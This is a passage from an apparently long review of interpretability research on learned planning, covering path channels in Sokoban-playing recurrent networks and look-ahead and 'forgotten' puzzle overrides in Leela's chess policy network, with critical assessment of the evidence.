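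The 82.5% success rate given earlier for edits along the box probe's direction counts an edit as successful if the researchers could get the box to go in at least one of the three other directions without an obvious deadlock. The average success rate for a single chosen direction was 49.3%. The network rarely followed an edit that would have pushed a box somewhere it would get stuck, which suggests that other parts of its state still affected the move.

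Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate DRC(3,3) network and probed it in much the same way. Their probes, which used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square, did far better than probes given the board itself, so they were not simply computing the moves from the layout. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares helped little, which means the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

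The researchers then tested whether they could make the network follow a worse plan. They designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player and 25 with a short and a long route for a box, then rotated and reflected each to get 200 levels of each type. In the network's state, they marked the squares of the short route as "never used" and added the first direction of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route.

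| Layer edited | Player's route | Random edits | Box's route | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits were about as large as the real ones, so disturbance alone can't explain the difference. The results are also stronger than a change in one move would be, because the network had to finish the whole level along the new route.

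Bush and colleagues displayed the probes' predictions at each tick to see how plans formed. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, the network first planned a direct route through an obstacle, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues say this process resembles a parallel two-way search. When the network had 15 extra ticks before its first move, the plans decoded by the probes came steadily closer to what it eventually did.

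Measurements show that plans grow over time, but the two-way search is an interpretation of selected examples. A probe also shows only the most likely direction at each square and can't show what makes a route grow or disappear.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used this work to test Station, a system in which several AI agents do research together. Chung is also an author of the original study. Du and Chung gave the agents a trained network and asked them whether it forms plans, but didn't show them the original results. They had divided those results into 11 findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33. The agents did best on the probes, did less well on interventions, and missed the two-way planning. Their work supports the probe results only mildly because, although they had no internet access, their language models may have seen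 the 2025 paper in training. That they missed the two-way planning isn't much evidence against it, because they generally had trouble building on what the probes found.

### Reading the plan without a probe

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their network and found that many of them, which they call path channels, hold parts of the plan directly, so they didn't need probes. If a "box right" channel has a high value at some square, the network will push a box right from that square.

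| Type of channel | Number | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Player movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The player's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three types make up the 59 path channels. Some have strongly negative values where others have positive ones, and many are offset from the board by a square or two. Below, "positive" means in favour of a move, whatever the channel's sign.

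One direction can have several channels partly because they cover different periods. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict those from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box now has to cross a square heading right, and 20 moves later another has to cross the same square heading down. A short-term channel holds the push to the right, and a long-term channel holds the push down.

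The weights show how the second push waits its turn. Leaving out a memory term that matters less, the value h of a channel at a square is roughly

h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j),

where μ is an average and the layer computes i, j and o from the board, the layer before it and its own previous state. The number j is between 0 and 1 and works like a valve. While the push to the right is pending, it keeps j low in the short-term "down" channel. After that push, j rises and the long-term channel's "down" can pass into the short-term one. The formula is only approximate. Replacing the omitted memory with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by about 21%.

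### From path segments to a move

Taufeeque and colleagues describe how the network builds a plan from its weights. As a procedure for a person to follow, it would be roughly this:

1. Start a path segment at each box, at each target and at the player.
2. Extend the segments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and the player and backward from the targets. Prefer to go straight on, but also allow turns.
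3. Put negative values where a segment would run into an obstacle or past its end point.
4. Let negative values spread back along a segment and weaken it.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, let the stronger one suppress the other.
6. Copy the box's path to the squares where the player must stand to push it, and connect the player to the start of that path.
7. Make the move that the plan gives for the player's present square, remove it from the plan, and continue.

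Steps 1 and 2 come from kernels, the small tables of weights that a layer applies at every square. A box that moves right from one square arrives at the next square to the right, so a forward kernel takes a positive value in the "right" channel and adds a positive value one square further right. A backward kernel adds a positive value one square to the left, since a box moving right could have come from there. Other kernels handle turns, and might take a push to the right and add a push down at the square where the box would arrive.

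These kernels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of the game's rules. The network learned this although it was never trained to predict the next position. Each kernel can carry information only one square, but the three layers and three ticks let a path grow by several squares before each move. On a 20-by-20 level, paths grew 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

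Step 6 mostly copies channels with a shift in position. For example, the player has to stand one square above a box to push it down, so the "player down" channel copies the "box down" channel one square higher. Separate channels then pick out the move at the player's square and spread it across the whole board, where the network's final layers read it.

### Two equally good routes

In one level, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The level shows how the network chooses between two equally good routes.

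| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| First step, second tick | Both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" have similar values at the box's square |
| Following ticks | The routes grow from the box and the target and make their turns |
| Second step, third tick | "Down" suppresses "right" at the box's square |
| Third step, second tick | The extension kernels have carried this choice along the route |

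The suppression comes from weights between the short-term channels. At each square, a direction adds to its own value and subtracts from the others, so a small lead grows quickly. Long-term channels aren't involved, so the network can keep later pushes that would otherwise conflict with the current one. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active.

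"Down" has the advantage here because it reinforces itself more strongly than "right". A person following step 5 would need to know this to predict the move. The rule "take the strongest direction" is short, but in a tie the move depends on the exact weights.

### A route that ends at a wall

Pruning works through the same kernels that extend a path. In a larger level, a segment grows backward from the target and reaches a square where it could go straight or turn. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so it goes straight, turns later and runs into a wall. The network puts a strong negative value there. The kernels then carry this value back along the segment, which weakens the decision to go straight. The turn at the earlier square gains strength, and a new segment from there eventually meets the one growing from the box.

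Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by making the negative values at the wall positive. The network then kept the bad route and tried to continue it through the wall.

They also tried this on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan next to a square with a negative value had lost more than half its strength in one step. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, such as suppressing rival directions. The test supports the pruning mechanism in cases where pruning looked likely. It doesn't measure what share of abandoned routes disappear this way, or how often pruning changes the player's move.

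This pruning is more concrete than the threshold in the four-in-a-row model, because researchers can see the partial plan before it disappears, find the value that removes it, and change that value to preserve the plan. The pruning is also reversible in principle, since a weakened route can grow again if the values around it change.

### The first route to connect

The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, but the procedure has no step that measures their lengths. The shorter route has fewer squares to fill, so its segments usually meet first. Once they do, the complete route becomes stronger and suppresses the other.

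To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They inserted both into the network's state at the start, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which arrived with a higher activation. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short route.

On ordinary levels, "take the shortest route" and "take the first route to connect" would often predict the same move. They predict different moves from the altered starting states, where the second rule describes the network better. But this evidence comes from a single hand-built level, and when the gaps were equal, the longer route's win again depended on the strength of the kernels.

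### Testing the channels

In the memory reset described earlier, erasing path channels lowered the solve rate about four times as much as erasing the same number of other channels. The network could still recompute the erased channels from the current board, so the test measures how much it relies on a plan carried from one step to the next.

In another test, the researchers edited the channels to make the player take a different action, using 10,000 moments of play.

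| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 53.2% |

The results in the first two rows are the least surprising, since the final layers read the move from those channels. The box-movement result is more informative because the box-movement channels represent pushes that may be many steps away.

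Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low score for player movement to moves where the player is pushing a box. If edits to these channels always worked when the player was walking and never when it was pushing, a score of 53.2% would mean the player was walking in about 53% of cases. They don't report the success rate for walking moves alone, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Stretching the plan to larger levels

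If the kernels extend plans, strengthening them should let the network plan over longer distances. On a 40-by-40 version of the level with the dead end, the original network failed because its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. The network solved the level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update its state by a constant.

The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its appendix on larger levels gives 1.2. The appendix also shows the network with a factor of 1.4 stuck in a loop on a 40-by-40 level while other activations change chaotically, so 1.2 is probably the correct figure for the successful run.

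A simple calculation shows why a slightly larger factor could do harm. Suppose a path keeps 80% of its strength with each new square.

| Factor | Strength kept per square | Strength after ten squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 3.11 |

With a factor of 1.4, the signal grows as it travels. The real network limits how large its activations can get, but a wrong path might still become too strong for negative values to remove. The 80% figure is invented, and the real kernels don't all have the same strength.

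The success supports the claim that fading paths limit the network on large levels. It is weaker evidence about the path channels in particular, because the researchers strengthened the connections between all channels. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. The network's final layers work only on 10-by-10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move. On medium levels, this probe agreed with the original final layers 77.9% of the time.

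### Four more networks

A procedural explanation would be less useful if every training run produced a different procedure. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from other random starting points and used a program to label their channels. Each network had 21 to 28 box-movement channels and six to eight player-movement channels. All four had similar kernels for extending paths, and most also showed the pattern in which directions suppress one another.

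The program is less reliable than the manual inspection. On the original network, its F1 score for finding the box and player channels was 73.7%. The researchers don't report repeating the memory resets, the edits or the pruning test on the other networks. So the parts appear in other networks too, but the evidence that they work together in the same way comes mainly from one network.

In the original network, the mutual suppression was in place after 19 million of 2 billion training steps. The 2024 study found that most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million. Similarly, in Bush and colleagues' network, plans became readable at about the same time as extra thinking began to help. This timing fits the idea that the mechanism produces the benefit, though many other abilities probably improve early in training too.

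### What the procedure leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial. They have no label for 21 of the 96 channels and describe the 29 combined channels only loosely. The memory reset suggests that whatever the unlabelled channels store between steps isn't very important, but these channels could still contribute to the computation within a step.

Even the labelled channels contain more information than their labels describe. The researchers tried to predict each channel's values from the objects on the board and the moves the network later made. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels and 0.48 for combined ones. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation. If the account is right, some of the remaining variation should come from rejected routes, which appear in the channels but not in the later moves. The researchers therefore treat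 these figures as lower limits.

The procedure leaves some of the network's behaviour unexplained. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which can save walking, but the procedure doesn't predict when the network will switch boxes. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the player by one square, can also change which route the network picks. The procedure allows plans to improve over time, but it has no rule for when the player will walk in a loop to wait for a better plan.

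The 2025 study's biggest omission is that neither its main text nor its appendices report running the seven steps as a separate program and comparing the program's moves with the network's. The study's tests change the network and check whether the effects fit the description, so they are good evidence for the individual mechanisms. But in these tests the network still does everything the description leaves out, so we don't know how many of its moves the seven steps alone would predict.

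Such a program seems feasible. It would need a grid for each direction, rules for extending and suppressing paths, and a few numbers for their relative strengths. A researcher could run it on the medium levels and count how often it predicts the network's next push. She should compare it with an ordinary route-finding program, since both may predict correctly whenever a level has only one sensible push. The roughly 23% of medium levels that the network fails would be especially useful, because a faithful procedure should fail many of them for the same reasons.

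### Does it have values and a goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels resemble a learned value function, similar to the Q-values used in VIPER. Positive values spread from targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the network picks the direction with the higher value. This fairly describes how the channels affect the choice, since a high value favours a push and changing that value can change the push.

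But a value function should estimate future reward, and these numbers do so only loosely. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a route of 13 squares should be worth less than one of 7. As the researchers say, the channels don't include this penalty, and the network prefers shorter routes only because they usually connect sooner. Its bias towards "down" in a tie is also unrelated to reward.

The network also has a separate output that estimates future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would make it sensitive to the length of the plan, but they haven't shown this. Even if they are right, that wouldn't mean the network compares routes by reward, because the estimate comes after the plan and doesn't feed back into the layers that form it.

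The 2024 study is also evidence against the stronger claim. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to look for a representation of each plan's value and didn't find one. They also found no relation between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions explored by A*, a standard search algorithm. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the sense they had defined. The later work found competing routes and a mechanism for selecting one. The selection depends on a mixture of whether a route connects, how soon it connects, and how strongly the kernels carry it, rather than on an evaluation of the route.

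Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation the definition requires. Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding a shortest route, spreads outward evenly and stops at the first route that reaches the goal. Computer scientists call it search even though it doesn't calculate a separate value for each complete route. The Sokoban network's procedure is similar, but it spreads unevenly and can choose a worse route.

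The 2025 study also calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a term that, as Hubinger and colleagues use it, requires search with an explicit objective. *Pacing Outside the Box*, an online post announcing the researchers' replication of the Sokoban network, had already used the label, citing the network's improvement with extra thinking time. That evidence alone was weak, since extra time could improve many kinds of computation. The path channels are much stronger evidence because they show the network building and revising routes towards targets.

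The weaker part of the claim is that the network has an explicit objective. The network represents where the targets are, and paths grow from them. But the goal of getting boxes onto targets could be built into the kernels that start those paths, with no separate representation of it that the planning process uses. A thermostat also acts towards a set temperature, and few people would say that it searches for ways to reach it. The Sokoban network does much more than a thermostat, but goal-directed behaviour alone isn't enough to support the claim.

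A more direct test would be to change the goal and leave the rest of the network alone. A researcher could mark an empty square as a target in the channels that hold objects, and erase a real target from them. If the network then built a workable route to the false target, went around obstacles and pushed a box there, the planning process would be able to take the goal as an input. If it produced only a few stray path segments, the goal would be harder to separate from the rules for extending paths. The edits by Bush and colleagues changed the route to a target, and those by Taufeeque and colleagues changed the next action, so neither tested the effect of changing the goal.

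## A chess network that looks ahead and sometimes overrides what it finds

Researchers have found information about later moves inside a single forward pass of Leela's chess policy network, and have shown that this information affects which move the network picks. They have also found thousands of positions where a middle layer favours the winning move but the network outputs a different one. Nobody has traced a chess network's choices to its weights as closely as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban.

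### One token for each square

Leela's 15-layer network processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a word. Every square has a list of 768 numbers, which each layer updates. In each layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares. At the end, the network scores a move using only the numbers for the piece's starting and ending squares.

This last detail led Jenner and colleagues to think that if the network stores the present move at that move's squares, it might also store future moves at theirs.

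The original network also takes the seven previous positions as input. Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further to work without them, because altering one position is much easier than inventing a history to match it. The adjusted network played as well as the original.

### Positions that a weak network gets wrong

A player can often find a good chess move without looking ahead, so an experiment on ordinary positions might miss look-ahead even if the network uses it elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning first move and a known best line for both sides. The researchers count each side's move separately, so the "third move" is the first player's second.

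They filtered the puzzles with the help of a weak network that has only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if:

- the weak network gave no more than 10% to any of the player's moves in the best line
- Leela gave at least 50% to each of those moves
- the weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that there was only one likely continuation.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed the filter. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate on h4. Sacrifices like this are common in the filtered set. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering.

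### Information at the square of a later move

For activation patching, the researchers needed a second version of each position in which the winning move no longer worked. They generated a few hundred variants by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's probability for it. From these, they used the variant that changed the weak network's output least. This makes it more likely that any difference inside Leela comes from something subtler than a new pawn attacking the knight's square, for example.

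They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the variant. The replacement had the largest effect at the altered square in the early layers and at the first move's destination square in the last layers. Both results follow from how the network is built. Surprisingly, replacing the activations of the third move's destination square also had a large effect in the middle layers.

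Replacing that square's activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares not already mentioned, and these averaged 0.55. In the example, disturbing h4 makes the network less likely to move its knight to g6, although h4 plays no part in the knight's move.

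One attention head, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), seems to carry this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each pair of squares, and each entry controls how much one square receives from another. Setting the entry that links those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero had a much smaller effect. So this route is very important in some positions, but the network can apparently do without it in most.

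Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. These could help the network work out what a piece would do after it arrives on a new square. To test this, they took the heads that match the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from the square where it lands. They left open the connection to the square the piece came from, so the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

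Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's square from the activations, given the square of the first move. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the answer from the board by itself.

These results make a good case that later moves affect the present one in these positions. Jenner and colleagues note that they don't have a precise description of the algorithm, studied only one line of play in each puzzle, and chose unusually tactical positions. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, the single entry in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other entries combined. The part of the mechanism they describe best may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

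### Patterns that span several moves

A network could also need information about h4 without looking ahead in any general sense. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the pseudonymous writer p.b. (2024) argues that Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves. For example, it might have learned that a knight move to g6 is good when the enemy king is in the corner, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. Over many games, it could also learn exceptions, such as when an enemy bishop can drop back to block the check.

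A network like this would also play worse if someone disturbed its information about h4, since the pattern depends on whether the rook can get there. A probe might find the rook's move too, so the patching and probe results alone can't rule this explanation out.

The attention heads are harder to explain with a list of unrelated patterns, because the same head carries information between different squares in thousands of positions. But many patterns could share a part that checks whether a rook can reach a certain square. The two explanations are also ends of a continuous range. A network might detect only the checkmate on h4, any rook checkmate on the h-file, any rook checkmate, or any forced win. The more general the rule, the fewer special cases the network needs to store, and the shorter a procedure describing it can be.

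An experiment could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could train a network both to predict the best move and to detect whether a position contains a forced checkmate, leaving one type of checkmate out of the training data for the detection task only. If the network follows its own move predictions to the end of the line, it should still detect that type. If it relies on stored patterns, it might predict the right moves but miss the checkmate. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because the two tasks share most of the network and a general pattern could transfer from one to the other.

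The essay by p.b. reports a simpler test using Leela's value estimate on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move and most of them forced checkmates. Leela's policy found the first move in slightly more than half. Its estimated chance of winning was around 40% for the checkmates it solved and around 30% for those it didn't, whatever their length. If it had found the checkmates by looking ahead, we would expect the estimate to be close to 100% for those it solved. It also solved longer checkmates more often than short ones, while we would expect a player who calculates to do the opposite.

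I would expect

 a low estimate for the long checkmates under either explanation, since a checkmate in eight is probably far beyond what the network can calculate in one pass. The short ones are better evidence for p.b.'s view. On the other hand, the test didn't exclude problems whose first move a weak network could guess, so Leela may have found many of these moves without knowing why they win. The essay accepts that the results also fit a mixture in which patterns do most of the work and look-ahead contributes now and then. That is compatible with what Jenner and colleagues claim, because they tested only positions where guessing is unlikely to succeed.

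### How far ahead, and in which positions

Cruz extended the experiments to longer lines and found that the network uses information about moves up to the seventh, which is the player's fourth, counting both sides' moves and including the present one. This seems to be close to the limit, because a probe predicted the seventh move's square only slightly better than a probe on a random network did, and patching that square had a small effect.

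How much a later move matters depends on where the pieces land. Cruz sorted the puzzles by whether successive moves go to the same square. The pattern is easiest to see in the last three moves of a line: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

| Squares of the three moves | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | strong |
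| A, B, C | All three moves go to different squares | moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | weak |

This order holds for the third and fifth moves, and partly for the seventh. L12H12 also seems to respond to the same patterns at different points in a line. It can carry information from the squares of the third and fifth moves, and to a small extent from the seventh's. One mechanism therefore appears to work at several distances, which is some evidence that the network doesn't have a separate rule for every combination.

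Other results make the mechanism look less uniform. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't. Some types of puzzle don't depend strongly on any single head, and one type, with five moves, doesn't fit Cruz's account of L12H12 at all. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't show whether the network is truly planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

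Probes can read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the squares of those moves has little direct effect. A procedure that includes the step "work out the opponent's best reply" may therefore describe information that the network has but not how the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding it doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

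### Two moves at once

Cruz's test of alternative moves comes closest to showing how a chess network handles candidates. It used only positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and where the reply and follow-up to each were clear. The player's two first moves and two follow-ups also had to land on four different squares, and the line couldn't end in checkmate. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

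The two first moves are labeled A and B here. Disturbing the square where B lands made the network more likely to play A, as expected. But disturbing the square of the follow-up to B often had the same effect, and disturbing the square of the follow-up to A often made the network more likely to play B. So the network holds information about what comes after each move, and this information affects its choice.

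This goes beyond look-ahead along a single line, but it is less clear whether the network compares the two lines, because its probabilities must add up to 100%. If A and B each have 50% and the patch lowers B's score until B has 40%, A rises to 60% whether or not anything in the network compared them. L12H12 fits this simpler account because, in these puzzles, it carried information from each follow-up to its own first move, with little sign of exchange between the two lines.

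A short procedure for these positions might be "Score each move partly by its follow-up, then play the move with the highest score." This procedure would count as search under the definition used for Sokoban if the scores evaluate the outcomes of the lines, but the experiment doesn't establish that they do. The four groups of puzzles Cruz reports are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

It also provides little evidence about pruning, because both moves were still serious options at the end. We don't know how many other moves the network follows up, or what makes it stop.

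### Reading a move from every layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tracks how moves gain and lose probability across the network's layers by finding what the network would play if it stopped early. It uses a version of the logit lens, a technique first used on language models. The researchers set the contributions of all layers after a chosen one to zero, keep the rescaling steps that those layers apply, and send the result to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities. This gives a complete set of move probabilities for the chosen layer.

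They didn't train anything to do this. Some related methods train a small translator to make each layer's reading resemble the final output, but that would tend to hide the disagreements between earlier layers and the output that are of interest here.

The readings could be meaningless, since the network's training only concerns its final output. To check, the researchers had the layers play chess against one another. The table gives some of the resulting ratings, with layers numbered from 0.

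| Moves read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the whole network) | 2,268 |

Playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, changes little through the middle layers and then rises steeply. The readings clearly contain some chess knowledge, but a middle layer may rate poorly partly because its information isn't yet in a form the output stage can use.

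From layer to layer, the network reorders the moves rather than becoming more certain of a vague initial preference for the best one. The overall spread of the probabilities stays about the same. The change in order was measured with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between a layer's order and the final order stays near zero through the middle layers and rises sharply only around layer 12.

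In one puzzle, the reading before the first layer favours queen moves. Early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours checks, and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. All of these moves lose, and only the final output favours the correct move, a knight sacrifice.

The readings show which moves were ahead at each stage, but researchers need interventions to find out why one fell behind. A move can lose its lead because later layers add support for another move, without any step that evaluates and rejects it. The readings alone therefore don't justify describing the network as a player who considers a capture, rejects it and tries a check.

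### Forgotten puzzles

The researchers call a puzzle forgotten when a middle layer favours the winning move but the final output doesn't. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, using almost the same filter as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so in forgotten puzzles the network can finish the winning line but doesn't choose its first move.

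Chance could produce some forgotten puzzles, because only one of many layers has to favour the right move. But chance is unlikely to explain most of them. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move is still ahead after the last layer's attention step, and only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, puts another move first.

The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the winning move is usually a check or a capture. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of these puzzles. Almost half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are checkmates in two.

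In 97.0% of puzzles, the network's value estimate gave a higher chance of winning after the winning move than after the move it had picked. The researchers got these estimates by running the network on the position after each move. Those runs started one move further on, so they don't prove that the same judgement was available during the original pass.

The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. In one checkmate in two, the network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%. Removing the single entry in L12H12 reduced this to 1.0%, so even this small probability depended largely on look-ahead. Probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so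 part of the difference may come from the positions themselves.

The interventions had somewhat smaller effects on failed puzzles than on solved ones. Still, look-ahead seems to work in much the same way on both, and a failure to find the winning line can't explain most of these mistakes.

### Steering away from safe play

The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they took terms from the 2016 version of Stockfish, such as king safety and threats, and calculated how much each legal move changes them. They then averaged these changes using a layer's move probabilities:

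preference = Σ (probability of the move × change in the term).

If a layer gives 60% probability to a move that improves king safety by 30 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 20, its preference for king safety is (0.6 × 30) − (0.4 × 20) = 10 points. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

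To test whether this shift causes the mistakes, the researchers used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the network's activations that most increases a given preference. They then pushed the activations along that direction or against it. Pushing against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, at layer 13, worked best. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

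This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but the push does more than undo overrides. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The published percentages imply that the general set contains roughly 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 that no layer had solved. About 280 of the 519 gains therefore came from forgotten puzzles, and about 240, nearly half, came from puzzles with no earlier solution to restore.

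A likely reason is that aggressive moves such as sacrifices often solve puzzles, while in an ordinary game most sacrifices just lose a piece. The push was also large, at half the average size of the activations at that layer. A more selective intervention would restore forgotten moves without making the network more aggressive elsewhere.

### What training would have asked for

Another possible explanation for the forgotten puzzles is that the network is trained to match the results of a tree search, not to solve puzzles. If that search also favored the quiet moves, the network would be doing what it was trained to do, and calling its choices mistakes would be misleading.

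The researchers checked this by running the training search on the forgotten puzzles with its original settings. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, training would have pushed the network strongly towards the winning move.

"Play whatever the search would recommend" is a short description of what the training objective taught the network, and it predicts the network's moves reasonably well in general. On the forgotten puzzles, this rule would almost always predict the winning move, but it would be wrong every time because the network plays a different one. The network has apparently learned a preference that helps in most training positions and also applies it in rare positions where it doesn't help.

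The final layer still helps far more than it hurts, since removing it lowers the network's rating by about 600 points. The outer search can also correct the override. Given enough simulations, the full engine finds the winning moves in forgotten puzzles, though it needs more simulations than it would with the previous layer's probabilities.

### What a corrected procedure would need

The procedure "look ahead, then play the first move of the best line" describes something real in the network, but it predicts the network's moves better in some positions than in others.

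| Puzzles | Solved by the network | Forgotten | Forgotten as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General set | 8,860 | about 450 | about 5% |
| Filtered for look-ahead | 23,601 | 8,648 | 27% |

If the procedure found every solution that at least one layer finds, it would predict the network correctly in about 95% of these general puzzles but only 73% of the filtered ones. The 73% figure is probably a little too low, because the filtered set leaves out puzzles that Leela solved with less than 50% confidence. Even so, the procedure does worse in the positions that researchers chose because they require look-ahead.

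An obvious correction is to add a term for safety:

score = value of the line + w × safety of the move.

Suppose a sacrifice has a line worth 4 and a safety of −3, and a quiet move has a line worth 1 and a safety of 1. If safety has weight w, the sacrifice scores 4 − 3w and the quiet move scores 1 + w. The network plays the sacrifice when w is below 0.75 and the quiet move when w is above that.

The hard part is finding a safety rule that predicts which sacrifices the network rejects. In the general set, 26% of solved puzzles and 57% of forgotten ones involve a sacrifice. The network played about 2,300 sacrifices and found but then dropped about 260, so a procedure that rejected all sacrifices would be wrong far more often than one that ignored safety.

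The corrected procedure would also need a way to choose which lines to examine, a limit of about seven moves, and different weights for different types of position, given how much Cruz's results vary. Each addition makes the procedure longer. A researcher could fit the weights on half of the solved and forgotten puzzles and test whether the procedure predicts the overrides in the other half. The test should also include ordinary positions where a tempting sacrifice fails, since the procedure has to predict when the network correctly rejects a sacrifice.

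Nobody has yet explained precisely how the network carries out the override. The Stockfish terms are only proxies for whatever the network represents, and they describe the position after one move. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the steering and look-ahead experiments on just one. The last feed-forward step is a natural place to look next, since most of the overrides happen there and it has only 1,024 hidden units per square. If a small group of these units lowers the score of sound sacrifices, removing the group should restore the winning moves in forgotten puzzles. Testing whether the network then also plays unsound sacrifices would show what else those units do.

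## Unusual positions where a fitted procedure stops predicting the network

Two procedures can agree on almost every position in ordinary games and still disagree whenever a rare arrangement of pieces comes up. Suppose the arrangement appears in one position in 10,000. A procedure that is wrong only about these positions still matches the network 99.99% of the time, and a random test of 1,000 positions has about a 90% chance of including none of them. But an opponent who can steer the game towards the arrangement may reach it in every game.

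### Bad moves and bad predictions

A blunder in an unusual position counts against a procedure only if the procedure predicted a different move. Bad play and bad prediction are easy to confuse when a procedure assumes that the network plays sensibly, because every blunder is then a wrong prediction. The forgotten chess puzzles and the forced wins that AlphaZero agents missed in four-in-a-row count against procedures that make this assumption, but not against one that predicts which wins the network will miss.

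### Simplified networks that match only on familiar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how well simplified versions of a network predict the original on familiar and new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. In the tests, the network had to produce the correct closing bracket for an opening bracket at least ten places back.

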